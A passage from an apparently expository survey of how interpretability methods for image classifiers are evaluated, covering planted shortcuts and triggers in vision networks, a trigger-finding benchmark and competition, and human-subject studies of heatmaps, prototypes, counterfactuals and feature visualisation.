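They called a network faulty if this probability was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every class and shortcut.

They then compared heatmaps from faulty and sound networks. The table gives the SSIM between each method's heatmap and a reference map that marks only the tag.

| Pictures with the hospital tag | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
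|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, faulty network | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, sound network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, faulty network | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, sound network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

An engineer needs to tell a faulty network from a sound one, so the difference between the two rows matters more than the row for faulty networks alone, where guided backpropagation clearly does best. For bone age, the difference is 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.20 for guided backpropagation. For dog breeds, it is small for every method, and the gradient maps match the tag better when the network doesn't rely on it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and a task that includes only faulty networks can't reveal this.

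To test whether heatmaps would alert an engineer who doesn't suspect a shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' heatmaps on pictures without the tag. The more similar the maps, the less reason the engineer has to become suspicious. For bone age, the SSIM was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the other methods. The low values are hard to interpret because the maps of two sound networks might differ as much, and the engineer usually has only one network to look at. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unsuspected shortcut. The heatmaps failed to reveal the blurred background even when the evaluator knew about it.

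TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user supplied them as concepts, but it did not detect the blur. It did not falsely flag the network that had no planted shortcut. The scores for ordinary medical concepts did not change enough to warn a user who had not thought to test for a tag.

In a second study, 200 people, some of them warned about possible shortcuts, rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. Without the warning, the faulty network's median rating was 3 among people shown SmoothGrad, TCAV or the most influential training pictures, and 4 among people shown only predictions. With the warning, it was 2 for TCAV and still 3 for the other two methods. Adebayo and colleagues count only the warned TCAV group as having rejected the network. Yet even without a warning, people shown SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty network a median of 3 and the sound one a 4, so these methods had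 some effect, though probably not enough to stop a release. People shown training pictures gave both networks a 3, so the pictures may only have made them more cautious.

### Twelve triggers in an ImageNet classifier

If heatmaps depend on having the right image, methods that need no image should have an advantage. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark to test such methods in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a small share of the images or labels changed, until each of 12 triggers led to a wrong class chosen at random. The success rates below come from the report on a later competition, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024).

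| Type | Triggers | Example | Pictures on which the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | Smiley gives "bullfrog" | 92 to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82 to 100% |
| Object that occurs naturally | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | Fork gives "cicada" | 31 to 43% |

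The 2023 paper reports higher rates for the natural objects, at least 40 per cent for all but one. Half of the patches and styles work on only one class. For example, the strawberry makes the network classify a red wolf as a goose but should not affect how it classifies other animals. The network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so an ordinary test set would give little sign that anything was wrong.

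Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained the trigger, an advantage that a real user would not have. They used only the patch triggers, whose outlines are known, on 100 pictures and two networks. They scored each method by the pixel-by-pixel correlation between its heatmap and the patch's outline. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector. The outline is a slightly unfair reference for patches that work on a single class. When a strawberry patch makes a network classify a red wolf as a goose, both the wolf and the strawberry contribute to the result, but a heatmap that marks part of the wolf scores lower.

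They then tested seven synthesis methods without giving them any picture of the trigger. Four were versions of feature visualisation, aimed either at the output for the wrong class or at units inside the network that contribute to it. The fifth, TABOR, comes from research on detecting planted triggers. The sixth makes adversarial patches, which are small images that an optimiser adjusts until the network gives the target label wherever one pastes them. The seventh, robust feature-level adversaries, makes such patches by adjusting the internal values of an image generator. Because this method did best, Casper and colleagues added two variants of it. One retrains the generator to produce a range of patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches for natural images that produce activations in the network similar to those from the synthetic patches.

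One hundred people judged each method, and another hundred saw the images from all nine methods together. For each trigger they looked at ten images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. With the best method, people picked the right trigger 49 per cent of the time. TABOR and two of the four versions of feature visualisation showed no convincing success. Images of internal units helped less than images of the output for the wrong class. No method worked in general for the style triggers. The people who saw all the images did best overall, because different methods succeeded on different triggers.

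The multiple-choice format may have inflated some of these results. TABOR's images looked essentially like noise, but noise can resemble one option more than the others, and Casper and colleagues suspect that this produced some correct answers by coincidence. They also replaced the participants with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and found that people were more accurate and more consistent.

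Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods do more with less. This is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't measure it directly, because they scored the heatmaps against outlines and the synthesised images by people's answers. A direct comparison would show the heatmaps to another group of people and ask them the same questions. But that group would also see the photographs, and a smiley stuck onto a wolf is easy to notice without a heatmap. The evaluator would therefore also need a control group that saw only the photographs and the wrong labels.

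### Why the edge detector wins on one score and loses on another

In an earlier analysis of the same 16 methods, Casper and colleagues got a different result for the edge detector. They scored each heatmap by its average absolute difference from the outline. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but all except occlusion nearly always lost to a blank map.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. A picture has 100 cells, and the trigger covers 8 of them. The reference is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere.

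| Map | Average difference (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: 0.6 on the trigger, 0.1 everywhere else | 0.124 | 1.00 |
| Faint: 0.2 on ten cells, one of them on the trigger | 0.096 | 0.02 |
| Edge detector: 1 on thirty cells, four of them on the trigger | 0.300 | 0.13 |
| Blank: 0 everywhere | 0.080 | undefined |

The average difference penalises all brightness outside the trigger. Since the trigger is small, a map can score well just by being dark. The faint map, which almost misses the trigger, scores better than the clear one, and the blank map scores best. Correlation ignores overall brightness and measures only whether the map is brighter on the trigger than elsewhere. It ranks the clear map first and the edge detector above the faint map. The blank map has no variation, so its correlation is undefined.

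Correlation is the better choice here, because a person who looks at the clear map would find the trigger at once. But a map with one bright spot in the middle of the smiley would also be enough to raise suspicion, even though its correlation with the full outline would be low. A heatmap that loses to an edge detector on this score may therefore still be useful. The result for occlusion is the best supported, since it came out ahead under both scores. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion is known to struggle with very small or very large features and with sets of features, so its success with these patches may not extend to other faults.

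### The competition

In the first of the 2024 competition's two challenges, entrants had to produce images or captions that helped people identify the 12 triggers more than 49 per cent of the time. Yun and colleagues set the new record by fine-tuning an image generator, extending a method that Casper and colleagues had added to the benchmark.

For the second challenge, the network contained another four natural triggers that the organisers kept secret. Entrants knew which wrong class each trigger produced and could use any method to find the trigger.

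| Entry | Spoon gives "lawn mower" | Carrot gives "drum" | Chair gives "coho salmon" | Potted plant gives "punching bag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Found | "Barrel" | "White dog" | "Boxing gloves" |
| Prototype Generation | Found | Found | Found | "Christmas tree" |
| FEUD | Found | "Basket" | Found | Found |
| TextCAVs | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Yun and colleagues | Found | Found | Found | Found |

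These triggers worked on only 18 to 40 per cent of pictures, so a method can find a fault even when it affects a minority of pictures. In some of the wrong guesses, SNAFUE seems to have returned features of the class itself instead of the trigger, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves go with a punching bag.

Both entries that found all four triggers used a second network without them. One was TextCAVs, a relative of TCAV that needs only the name of a concept, which took third place in the competition (*TextCAVs*, 2024). It lists the concepts that affect a class much more in the altered network than in an ordinary one. Yun and colleagues compared the two networks' predictions. Someone looking for a fault that nobody planted may have no clean network to compare with. Another network trained on the same photographs would probably have learned the same shortcut, so the comparison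 would hide it. TextCAVs also lets a user test guesses one at a time without a second network, but the user has to think of the right concept.

Across the benchmark and the competition, at least some methods helped people find every patch and every natural object, but the styles remained difficult. Casper and colleagues offer two explanations. Current methods may be poor at showing styles, or these styles may be too hard for people to recognise, which would be a fault of the task.

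### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults are often stronger and simpler than natural ones. The smiley is small, distinct and nearly always effective, and Adebayo and colleagues kept only networks that followed the shortcut more than 85 per cent of the time. Natural shortcuts can be harder to see. For example, Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which may not leave a mark that anyone could outline. The blurred backgrounds and the styles, which most methods missed, are closer to such cases. Designers can gradually weaken a fault by changing the share of correct captions or Zhou and colleagues' $r$, and record where each method stops finding it.

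Planted triggers may in one respect be harder to find than natural shortcuts. The wolf classifier relied mainly on snow, so an image synthesised for "wolf" should show it. An image synthesised for "cicada" can show the wings, legs and bark learned from ordinary photographs, and the planted fork is a minor addition to these. The competitors who built Prototype Generation found that maximising the class score tended to bring out ordinary features and hide the trigger, so they changed what they optimised. A method could therefore do badly with triggers and still be good at revealing a shortcut that dominates its class.

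Planted triggers also make a fault easy to recognise once the user has seen it. If a network has been trained to associate forks with the label "cicada", the association is plainly odd. Casper and colleagues point out that any network trained on ImageNet will associate forks with food, and most people would not see a problem in an image that shows this link. With natural faults, the user has to notice the feature and then decide whether it ought to matter.

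The task also changes with how much the user knows in advance. Participants who are given a list of eight options know that a trigger exists and that it is one of eight things, so they only have to match an image to a description. The competition removed the list, but its entrants were specialists who knew which four classes to examine. An engineer whose network has an unsuspected fault has a thousand classes to examine and doesn't know whether any of them is faulty. A comparison meant to support claims about this engineer should give participants no list, mix faulty networks with sound ones, and count false alarms as well as discoveries.

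Casper and colleagues say that their benchmark is neither a perfect nor a sufficient measure of a method's value, and that it offers one kind of evidence among others. They add that failing it is not strong evidence against a method. A heatmap that cannot help anyone discover an unseen fork may still show an engineer why the network got a particular photograph wrong.

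## Tasks for human participants

Evaluators can ask people to name a planted trigger, predict the classifier's answers for new pictures, judge whether one of its answers is right, or pick the picture that most strongly activates one unit inside the network. People may be able to do these tasks using only the pictures and what they already know, so evaluators have to compare people who see the explanation with people who don't.

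| Job | Source of the right answer | How people can succeed without the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the classifier's label for a new picture | The classifier's output | By naming the animal, if the classifier is usually right |
| Say whether a prediction is right | The true label | By recognising the animal |
| Name the feature that biases the classifier | The design of the data and tests of the classifier | By comparing pictures that got different labels |
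| Pick the picture that activates a unit | The unit's activation | Hardly at all, beyond guessing |

The first task suits testing a claim that explanations teach people how a classifier behaves. The second suits a product whose users check each prediction, the third suits debugging, and the fourth suits research on the parts of a network.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

Someone who understands a classifier's rule should be able to apply it to new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) based an online test with 1,150 people on this idea in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, and used it to compare six attribution methods. The methods were plain gradients (called Saliency in the paper), gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and occlusion.

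Colin and colleagues chose three pairs of classes, each for a different use of explanations. The first, Husky vs. Wolf, repeats the snow experiment of Ribeiro and colleagues. Explanations had helped people in that experiment, so this pair also tests whether the new measure can detect a benefit. The second pair, Leaves, consists of two plant families that people cannot tell apart by the outline of the leaf. Participants have to learn from the classifier which veins or edges matter, much as a botanist might learn from a network that has found a new way to sort fossils. The third pair, kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, is used to study whether explanations help people understand a classifier's mistakes, because a ResNet-50 often confuses the two. Earlier work had found heatmaps useless on ImageNet, and they wanted to know whether a better experiment would change that result.

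Each participant completed three sessions. In each session, they studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, and most groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new pictures without heatmaps.

Hiding the heatmaps during the test prevents them from giving away the classifier's answers. For example, a method might colour the whole picture blue whenever the classifier answers "Wolf" and red whenever it answers "Husky". Participants who saw these maps during the test would predict every answer correctly without learning anything about snow. The five studied pictures stayed available during the test, so participants did not have to rely on memory. However, the test only measures whether participants learn rules that carry over from one picture to the next, so a heatmap that correctly explains one odd mistake does not improve a method's score.

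Prior knowledge is the other main confound. If a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, a person who ignores the heatmaps and names the animal will correctly predict 95 per cent of its answers. For the huskies and the foxes, Colin and colleagues therefore chose pictures so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which reduces the accuracy of this strategy to 50 per cent. They did not do this for the leaves because they did not expect online workers to know botany.

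Two further groups served as controls: one saw no explanations, and the other saw a null map, a heatmap that an older model of visual attention computes from the picture alone. If people look harder whenever they see a heatmap, the null-map group should improve too.

The score, Utility-K, divides the accuracy of people who studied $K$ pictures with explanations by the accuracy of people who studied the same pictures without them:

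$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for a new picture $x$, and $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ are the predictions of the two groups. After the first five pictures of huskies and wolves, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 77.6 per cent of the answers, and people without explanations correctly predicted 55.7 per cent. Utility-5 is 77.6/55.7, or 1.39. The ratios after ten and fifteen pictures are 1.29 and 1.34. Grad-CAM's overall Utility is the average of the three ratios, 1.34.

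| Explanation | Husky vs. Wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient (Saliency) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped people significantly on the huskies and wolves, while plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly on the leaves. No method helped on the foxes. An evaluator who had run only the husky and wolf test would have recommended Grad-CAM and dropped plain gradients, which tied for first on the leaves.

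Colin and colleagues suspect that the size of the cue explains the reversal. Gradient maps break up a large area such as snow into scattered specks, so people cannot tell whether the classifier uses the whole area or some pattern of small details. The maps look clean on small details such as the veins and edges of a leaf. Grad-CAM's coarse grid and occlusion's large patches cover the snow well but blur the veins.

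The columns of the table are on different scales. People who saw no explanations predicted 75 per cent of the answers for the leaves, compared with 62 per cent for the huskies and wolves. Perfect prediction would therefore score only 1.33 on the leaves, slightly less than Grad-CAM achieved on the huskies. Colin and colleagues also conclude from the null map that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is weak. The null group did slightly worse than the group without explanations on two pairs and slightly better on the third.

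### Where the evidence is and what it is

Colin and colleagues considered three reasons for the failure on the foxes. The maps might have been unfaithful, but deletion scores did not separate the useful maps from the useless ones. The maps might have been too complicated to read, but those for the foxes were no more complex than the others, as measured by how far a standard image format could compress them. The researchers favour the third reason, that a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for. Location is enough for the wolves, because anyone can see that a marked background is snow in one picture and grass in another. But if the map marks the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know whether the network responds to the ears' width, their outline or something else.

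To test this, they cut out the patches that each method marked as most important for each class. They then compared the patches from the two classes using LPIPS, a neural-network measure that approximates people's judgements of similarity. The scores, where higher means more alike, were between 0.24 and 0.31 for huskies and wolves and between 0.38 and 0.41 for the foxes. Across methods and pairs, the heatmaps helped less when the patches looked more alike.

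This fits the hypothesis, but Colin and colleagues go further and suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful above some level of similarity. One of their results is evidence against a fixed threshold. The patches from integrated gradients on the leaves scored 0.41, as high as any on the foxes, but that method still helped people significantly. There are also only three pairs of classes to compare. A direct test would be to give another group explanations that name the feature, such as "narrow ears", and see whether that group predicts the fox classifier better.

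The choice of foxes may have contributed to the result. Controlling for prior knowledge required a pair of classes that the network often confuses, and such classes tend to look alike. This control may therefore have selected a pair on which heatmaps had little chance of helping. The result is good evidence about these two similar fox classes but much weaker evidence about the other classes in ImageNet.

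### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

A person who works alongside a classifier has to decide when to overrule it. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested 320 lay people and 11 machine learning researchers on this task. Participants saw a picture with a ResNet-34's label and confidence score, and said whether the label was right. One group of lay people saw only this information. A second group also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM, and a third saw one from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best preserves the class score. As a control, another group saw a heatmap from a network that marks the most striking object in any picture without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training pictures from the predicted class whose internal activations in the classifier were closest to those of the picture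 being judged.

The pictures came from all of ImageNet or from its 120 dog breeds. In each set, the network had labelled a third correctly and a third wrongly. The remaining third were adversarial images, whose pixels the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail.

| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet, % correct | Dog breeds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
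| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Null map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did not do significantly better with either real heatmap than with the null map. On the dog breeds, they did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or the similar pictures than with no explanation. The adversarial dogs help explain this, because lay people tend to believe a wrong label when they see a heatmap that marks most of the dog's body or three photographs of a nearly identical breed.

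Whether the similar pictures help depends on the mix of test images. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how each group would do on ordinary pictures, with no adversarial ones and with easy and hard cases in their natural proportions. For the dog breeds, the group with similar pictures came first with 82.9 per cent. The network alone, with its label accepted whenever its confidence passed the best fixed threshold, got 81.1 per cent, and every other group did worse than the network. The same explanation is therefore among the most harmful in one mix and the most helpful in the other, so an evaluator has to choose the mix that the claim is about.

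On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the network alone scored 80.8 per cent, people with only the confidence score scored 84.8, and people with heatmaps scored up to 88.8. Most of the gain from adding heatmaps cannot come from information about the classifier, because the null map gave people a gain of the same order as the real heatmaps.

To measure prior knowledge, Nguyen and colleagues asked participants before each question whether they knew the class. Knowing it accounted for a difference of roughly 1 to 6 per cent in accuracy. They also showed every participant a short definition and three random training pictures of the predicted class. Because all the groups saw examples, the advantage of the similar pictures on ImageNet must come from their similarity.

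This job also depends on correct labels. Of the moderately hard ImageNet pictures that the group shown similar pictures misjudged, about 63 per cent had a debatable official label. People can also do the job well without understanding the classifier, since anyone who knows what a lorikeet looks like can reject the label "lorikeet" for another bird. A good score therefore shows only that an explanation helps people supervise a classifier, not that it shows how the classifier works. Scores based on marked regions cannot replace even this limited test. Their correlation with people's accuracy was at most 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero in the other cases.

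### Withholding the labels

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues dealt with prior knowledge by not telling participants which classes they were looking at. They ran 19 small studies with 950 people in total to compare four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet matches patches of the picture to patches from training pictures. ProtoTree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no steps, based on which of these training patches it finds in the picture.

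In the first task designed by Kim and colleagues, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. With pictures of birds, they believed 72 per cent of the correct predictions that came with Grad-CAM maps, and 67 per cent of the wrong ones. For the other three methods, they believed between 54 and 63 per cent of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this tendency to believe wrong predictions confirmation bias, and designed a second task to reduce it. Participants saw four possible predictions for the same picture, each with its own explanation, and chose the one they thought correct, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

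When the network had classified the bird correctly, participants chose the right option 71 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM, 55 per cent with ProtoPNet, 46 per cent with BagNet and 34 per cent with ProtoTree. When the network was wrong, which is when a user most needs help, the figure for Grad-CAM fell to 26 per cent, no better than guessing.

Without labels, a group that saw no explanations would have no basis for choosing an answer, so Kim and colleagues compared participants' results with chance. Hiding the labels prevents participants from using prior knowledge, but it also makes the task unlike the situation of most real users, who see the label and know something about birds. The study can show that an explanation carries information about which answer is right, but not how much it adds to what a user already knows.

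The explanations stay visible throughout, so they can reveal the answer. BagNet by design predicts the class whose heatmap is most strongly activated, so a person who compared the four maps carefully could always find the network's answer. But this raises scores only if participants can read the answer from the maps. When Kim and colleagues asked which class the network had predicted, participants were right only 50 per cent of the time on birds it had classified correctly, and 30 per cent on the others.

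Participants still liked having explanations. They said they would prefer a network without them only if it were 6 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 11 points more accurate for high-risk ones. Evaluators who ask people which system they prefer would therefore get a favourable answer even for explanations that hardly help.

### Whether to simplify an explanation for participants

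ProtoPNet's full explanation of one prediction consists of ten training patches with their source images, ten heatmaps, ten similarity scores and ten weights, but Kim and colleagues showed participants only the matched patches. The full ProtoTree has 511 decision points and takes up to ten steps to reach an answer. Participants saw the path up to the last two decisions, which they made themselves to choose one of four classes.

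Colin and colleagues object that complexity is an important property of an explanation, and that a comparison is unfair if the evaluator simplifies the explanations from some methods but not others. A page of patches and numbers takes more effort to use than a single heatmap. If the evaluator shortens the page, the score measures the shortened version rather than the method's original explanation.

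Simplifying ProtoTree was still justified, because pilot studies had shown that lay people found the full version overwhelming. If nobody can do a task, every complex method gets the same low score, and the scores don't show why. With the simplified version, it was possible to find a specific problem. Participants answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they understood how such a tree works. But ProtoTree's explanations rest on how similar it judges two patches to be, and its similarity scores had almost no correlation (0.06) with participants' own ratings.

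Whether simplification is acceptable therefore depends on the result. If a method fails even after the evaluator has simplified it, as ProtoTree did, the simplification matters little, because the full version would hardly have done better with the same people. If a simplified method does well, the result supports only the simplified version. Evaluators can also report separately how long participants take. The ProtoPNet studies took participants 13.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.9 for Grad-CAM, and the difference would have been larger with the full explanations.

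### Naming what biases the classifier

An engineer looking for a fault needs to know which features the classifier uses. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) chose identifying these features as their task after considering two others. The first was predicting a network's output, which had proved so hard in earlier studies that participants did poorly. The second was judging whether a network is fit for use, as Adebayo and colleagues asked their quality testers to do, but in Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies, people approved networks that they knew to be biased.

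To rule out prior knowledge, the study uses two invented animals, each made of eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a Stretchy has that pair moved outwards. At some intermediate leg positions, the two are impossible to tell apart by their legs, but colour helps because Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks also correlates with the type of animal, but only when the leg position already identifies it. Background and posture vary independently of the type.

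Sixt and colleagues checked what the network had learned from these data by changing one attribute at a time and recording the effect on the output.

| Attribute | Predictions that flip | Share of the change in output that a straight line explains ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 |

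Changing the block shape flips a hardly larger share of predictions than bending the animal does, but it tends to push the output in a consistent direction, while bending pushes it either way. The reference answer counts legs, colour and shape as relevant and everything else, including bending, as irrelevant. That is a reasonable choice, but a participant who correctly noticed that bending sometimes changes the prediction would lose a point.

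Sixt and colleagues also designed a demanding baseline, a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy, with no explanation. They first tried the grid on 50 people to make sure that it left room for improvement. Of the 43 whose answers they kept, 86 per cent recognised that the legs matter, but only 49 per cent recognised that colour does.

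In the main study, each of 240 people saw one of three displays. One group saw the grid, and another saw counterfactuals, which show how a picture would look if the network's output were higher or lower. Sixt and colleagues could compute these exactly because their network also runs in reverse, from its internal features back to a picture. The third group saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network, shown as sample pictures with highlighted regions. The study left out heatmaps because colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so highlighting those pixels could not separate the two. The table shows the percentage of correct answers among the 192 people who passed the quality checks.

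| Display | All | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Averaged over all attributes, counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the grid, but this average hides two opposing effects. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, the harder of the two, but also led more people to believe that the background mattered. The counterfactuals did alter the background slightly, and 12 of the 21 people who noticed this took it as a sign of relevance.

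Participants who saw concepts scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the display must have misled them. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time, but the highlights usually covered the whole animal. The method may also have performed below its best here, since even the five concepts Sixt and colleagues selected correlated only weakly with the network's output.

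In their written answers, some participants across all three displays reasoned that colour could not matter because both animals came in both colours, and most of these participants missed the bias. When a shortcut holds only some of the time, scores depend on people's grasp of probability as well as on the explanation. To separate the two, evaluators can include an example of such a partial link in the participants' training, using a different feature from the one in the test.

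### Picking the picture that activates a unit

Feature visualisation often describes a single unit inside a network, and none of the tasks above involves units. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) uses a forced choice, a standard method in perception research. Participants see two photographs, one that activates a unit strongly and one that activates it very weakly. They have to pick the first, and guessing is right half of the time. To help them choose, the screen also shows nine reference images that activate the unit as much as possible and nine that activate it as little as possible.

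The reference images were either synthetic or photographs from ImageNet, which the researchers included as a simple baseline. In the first experiment, with ten participants and units from GoogLeNet, people were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without reference images they were close to chance, so the photographs they chose from offered few clues on their own. Correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average when the reference images were photographs.

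In a second experiment, with 23 participants, experts on neural networks did no better than lay people. With a single reference image, accuracy was about 65 per cent for synthetic images and 73 per cent for photographs. With all eighteen references, it was 72 per cent for synthetic images and 91 per cent for photographs, so the gap was wider when people saw more references. Borowski and colleagues also compared units that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations with randomly chosen ones, and found no significant difference.

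Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because the pictures to choose from are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations mainly to understand how networks treat natural pictures. This is a good answer for claims about natural pictures, but advocates of synthetic images also claim that these isolate the feature that causes the activation, which this task does not test well. If a unit responds to dogs' snouts, the photographs that activate it most will also show fur, collars and grass, and a participant can pick the right picture by the grass. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports that a follow-up from 2021 again found synthetic images helpful, but no more so than photographs.

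The 2023 study extended the forced-choice task to nine networks and 767 units. More than 1,900 people took part, and each unit received about 30 answers, all from different people. With photographs as references, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time, whichever network the unit came from. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every network on which the researchers tested them. Larger and newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

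Researchers had tuned the technique for producing synthetic images to GoogLeNet, so to compare networks, Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the optimisation for each one until the images activated their target units to a comparable degree. They produced no synthetic images for vision transformers because they did not consider the available technique sound.

All these figures come from an easy version of the task, in which the two photographs to choose from lie at the extreme ends of the unit's activations over the whole of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues made the choice harder for two networks. They kept the reference images but took the photographs from less extreme points, first the 99th percentile of activation, then the 95th and the 85th. Moving to the 99th percentile alone sharply reduced accuracy when the references were photographs, and lowered it almost to chance when they were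 synthetic images. A high score on the easy version therefore shows that people can recognise what activates a unit most strongly, but it is weak evidence that they understand the unit's ordinary behaviour.

The harder version would be unfair if a unit responded very strongly to one feature, such as snouts, and moderately to another, such as car wheels. Reference images of snouts would not help participants choose between images of wheels. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single smooth peak with no separate bump at the top. This makes the unfair case less likely but doesn't rule it out, because responses to two different features can overlap and still form a smooth curve.

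### Replacing participants with models

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann and colleagues released their participants' answers so that others can develop automatic measures and compare them with people. Their own first attempts at such measures failed, as they found no reliable link between how easily people understood a unit and either how sharply its activation is concentrated in one part of the picture or how rarely it responds.

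To validate an automatic measure, a researcher would have to show that it predicts people's accuracy on units not used to develop it. If the measure is meant for new networks, those units also have to come from networks not used to develop it. The measure has to predict which units people find easy, because units vary considerably in this respect even within a single network. Predicting people's average accuracy for each network would prove little, since these averages hardly differ.

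A model can also be a poor substitute for human participants because it detects more than they do. With BagNet, a short program could name the predicted class every time by adding up each heatmap, while people could name it for only half of the correctly classified birds. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to measure the attributes of their invented animals, and it detected the slight shift in background colour that 29 participants said they had not seen. On Casper and colleagues' planted triggers, however, CLIP was less accurate than people. An evaluator who uses a model in place of participants therefore needs human answers for each kind of explanation in the comparison, because the model may overrate one kind and underrate another.

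## How complex to make the task

In Colin and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps helped people predict the outputs of a classifier that relied on snow, but not those of one that distinguished two kinds of fox in ImageNet. The fox task had both smaller cues and more similar-looking classes, so we can't tell from this comparison alone which difference mattered. Designers face this problem whenever they choose how complex to make a task.

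If the task is a white box on a black picture, the designer can know almost exactly what the network responds to, so a heatmap that misses the box is the method's fault. But nobody needs an explanation of such a classifier, and a method that succeeds there may fail on photographs. A crowded photograph is closer to real use, but a low score on it can have several causes. The method may misrepresent the network, or the network may have learned a different rule from the one the designer intended. The reference answer may be wrong, or only one of several reasonable answers. If people take part in the evaluation, they may also misread a correct heatmap.

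A task's complexity depends on the size of the image, the clutter in it, the number of relevant regions, the way features combine, the similarity of the classes and the size of the network. A designer can change each of these while holding the others fixed.

### Seven rules for the same three objects

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022; not the Kim who is first author of HIVE) mainly varies how features combine. A network that detects baseball bats may look at the bat, or it may rely on the glove when it sees a player and on the bat only when it doesn't. Most tasks with a known answer involve a single relevant region, so they can't show whether a heatmap would reveal the second kind of rule.

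SMERF, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a box of 10 by 10 pixels and a box of 4 by 4. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives twelve groups of images. Kim and colleagues labelled the groups according to seven rules and trained a separate network for each rule.

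| Rule | The label is 1 if | Lowest accuracy in any group | Accuracy on stadium backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | the large box is present | 100% | 99% |
| Letter | the letter is B | 100% | 99% |
| Both boxes | both boxes are present | 96.8% | 93% |
| Conditional 1 | with the small box: the large box is present; without it: the letter is B | 95.0% | 98% |
| Conditional 2 | with the large box: the small box is present; without it: the letter is B | 91.3% | 99% |
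| Conditional 3 | with the small box: the letter is B; without it: the large box is present | 90.0% | 93% |
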